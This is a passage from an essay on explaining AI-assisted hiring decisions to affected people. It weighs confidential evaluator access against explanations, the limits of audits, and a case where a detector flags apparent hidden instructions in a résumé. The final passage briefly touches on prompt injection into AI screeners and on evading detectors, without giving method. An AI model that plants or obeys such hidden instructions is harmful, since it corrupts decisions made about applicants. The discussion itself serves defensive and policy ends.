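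### Can confidential access replace an explanation?

For some purposes, the public doesn't need a full explanation. To learn whether a safeguard works, people need a competent and honest person to test it and report the result, but they don't need to see the method of attack.

Confidential access works badly for someone who wants to contest a decision, because she may know something the evaluator doesn't. Suppose the candidate had a job during those eighteen months, but the software that converted her résumé into text dropped the line, and the tool penalised her for a gap that never existed. An evaluator with the weights, activations and full trace could find that the tool treated her the same as any candidate with a gap. The candidate would notice the mistake at once if the company told her that the gap had counted against her.

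A good audit wouldn't solve this either. If it found that the tool assessed 95% of applicants correctly, about ten of the 200 would still have wrong assessments, and none of them would know. She also couldn't use the Illinois law to find out. It concerns catastrophic risks, and CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that it doesn't let private citizens sue.

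When a company uses a language model to make a decision about someone, it can usually give that person the explanation she needs without revealing the model's weights, the full prompt or other people's files. She needs to know the main factors in the decision and the facts the company used about her, and she needs to be able to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

Explaining a decision is hardest when the reason for it involves a safeguard. Suppose a hiring tool rejected a candidate because a detector found what looked like hidden instructions in her résumé. Explaining exactly how the detector works would help people evade it. British courts face a similar problem in national security cases and use special advocates, lawyers who see secret evidence on a person's behalf. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, so they may be unable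 to ask them for an innocent explanation. But here the suspicious text is in the candidate's own résumé, so the hiring company can show her the passage and ask how it got there without revealing how the detector found it.
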